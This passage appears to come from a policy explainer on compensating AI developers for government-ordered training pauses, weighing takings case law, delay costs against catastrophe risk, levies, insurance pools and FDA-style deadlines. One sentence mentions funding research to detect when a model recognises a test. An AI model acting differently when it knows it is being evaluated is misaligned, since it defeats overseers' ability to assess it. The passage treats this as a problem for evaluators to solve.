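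*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month halt to almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe, which a planning agency imposed while it prepared a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that losing every use of their land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the land would recover its value when the moratorium ended, and said courts should apply the *Penn Central* test instead. It added that a moratorium longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

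Like this moratorium, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would stop an activity while officials write rules. But land keeps its value during a long pause, whereas AI models and chips quickly become outdated. The model in the $3 billion example would sell for only one year before a successor replaced it. After 32 months, chips written off over four years would have lost two-thirds of their value. A developer could argue that a long "temporary" ban had permanently destroyed its half-finished model. The government would reply that the chips could have been used for other work.

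An older case is closer in one respect, because the owners kept their property but could not use it. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers could produce materials needed for the war. The owners could not operate the mines for almost three years, and in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation. The Court relied heavily on the fact that the country had been at war. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property without payment in other emergencies too, but a court might not treat a forecast about an unfinished model as an emergency.

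*Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that owners tend to win when courts apply automatic rules, while the government does much better under the *Penn Central* balancing test. A developer blocked for a few months would therefore probably get no compensation. The outcome for a ban lasting years is harder to predict.

Suppliers and customers would have even less chance of compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government took over the steelmaker's output for the First World War. The court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A cloud company that lost a tenant because of a training ban would face the same objection.

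Congress could choose to compensate developers anyway. Musser recommends that laws affecting trade secrets include a procedure for claims, such as arbitration, because courts are then less likely to strike down the whole law. This procedure would also let the government stop a training run quickly and settle compensation later. Developers could still challenge the law on other grounds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how free speech protections and administrative law limit the licensing of models. A developer that won on those grounds might have the order cancelled instead of being paid.

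### The public's two costs

The public loses something whether or not the government enforces a delay. With a delay, people wait longer for the benefits of better models. Suppose the next models from all US developers would together be worth $120 billion a year to users, beyond what they pay. Delaying them all by 30 days would cost the public about $10 billion. If the models would also speed up a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by a month would lead to about 830 more deaths. The treatment might be delayed by less than a month, because clinical trials take up much of the time needed to develop one.

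Without a delay, people carry a larger risk of disaster. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion, even though nobody receives a bill unless the disaster happens. The formula used earlier for a hold applies to any delay, which is worth its cost when

Δp × H > C

Δp, the fall in the probability of disaster, replaces p × d. H is again the cost of the harm and C the cost of the delay. A $2 billion delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.8%. The table shows the reduction needed in other cases.

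| Cost of the delay | $100 billion disaster | $1 trillion disaster | $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $540 million | 0.54 points | 0.054 points | 0.0054 points |
| $2 billion | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |

For a government, C should include the public's losses as well as the developer's, but not sales that merely move to a rival.

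A company left to itself may delay too little, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. To the owners of a developer worth $50 billion, cutting the risk of losing everything by 0.2 percentage points is worth $100 million. They would refuse to pay $2 billion for it, although society would break even. Insurance would not make up the difference. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such an incident would also hurt competitors. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to sweeping regulation of the industry.

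People disagree about Δp partly because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there is no past rate to calculate. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion between the two groups did little to bring their estimates closer.

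Even people who agree on the total risk may disagree about how much one delay reduces it. To lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, a delay has to remove less than a hundredth of a 25% risk, but more than half of a 0.38% risk. A delay could also increase the risk if a less careful competitor took the lead.

The rule could justify almost any delay meant to prevent extinction. US agencies value a statistical life at about $13 million when they assess regulations. At that value, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth more than $4,000 trillion, and a $2 billion delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in two million. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction precisely enough to rule out a reduction that small. A government could reduce this problem by asking for evidence that the delay would fix a specific weakness.

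A law that demands too much certainty would prevent halts that are worth their cost. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic under which a judge could halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The word "imminent" could exclude a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss, even though the break-even rule would justify spending billions to remove that risk.

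### Ways to share the burden

Developers could pay for tests through an industry levy. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its third-quarter revenue. That is almost seven times the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Because every developer would pay, customers would probably bear part of the cost. The levy would also fund evaluators without making them depend on the company they were assessing.

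A larger levy could pay for compensation to developers whose models passed after an unusually long hold. It should not cover delays caused by a fault in the model, because compensating developers for those delays would give them less reason to find such faults themselves.

Taxpayers could fund the tests instead, which is reasonable to the extent that everyone benefits from lower risk. But this would subsidise companies that can easily afford to pay for the tests themselves. Public money makes more sense for research that no single developer has much reason to fund, such as better ways to detect when a model recognises a test.

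Insurance spreads the cost of accidents better than the cost of delays. Business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, so they would rarely cover an order to withdraw a model. Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large US reactors buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety. However, it would have fewer members than the nuclear pool, and a trillion-dollar disaster would cost far more than it could cover.

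Deadlines for regulators would limit the cost of waiting. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to complete most standard reviews in ten months and priority reviews in six. A drug is not approved automatically if the agency misses the date, but deadlines can still lead to hurried decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. Deadlines work best when combined with fees, because the agency needs enough staff to finish on time.

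### Whether fixed costs favour large companies

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic, after its share sale, can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a challenger would face the same expenses with a fraction of the money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. A wait also hurts a young company more if it has no older models to sell. If such a company had enough cash for a year, a 90-day hold would use up about a quarter of it.

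Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, provides some evidence for the objection. Economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that shortly after enforcement began in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the supplier market became about 17% more concentrated. Websites chose to keep the larger suppliers, though, so the fixed cost of compliance is not the only cause.

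The objection is weaker for companies training at the frontier. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion, so $50 million would add only 1% to 4%. The price of chips keeps out far more challengers than a safety test would. Smaller developers need more protection, and a law could exempt those whose models fall below a threshold of computing power or ability. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

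An exemption based on a company's size alone would be riskier, because a small company with a very capable model could cause as much damage as a large one, and its owners would have less to lose. Lawmakers could keep the safety requirements the same but lower a small developer's costs by paying for its tests from the levy and reviewing its model first. The FDA already waives the application fee for a qualifying small company's first drug, but the drug still has to meet the same safety and effectiveness standards.
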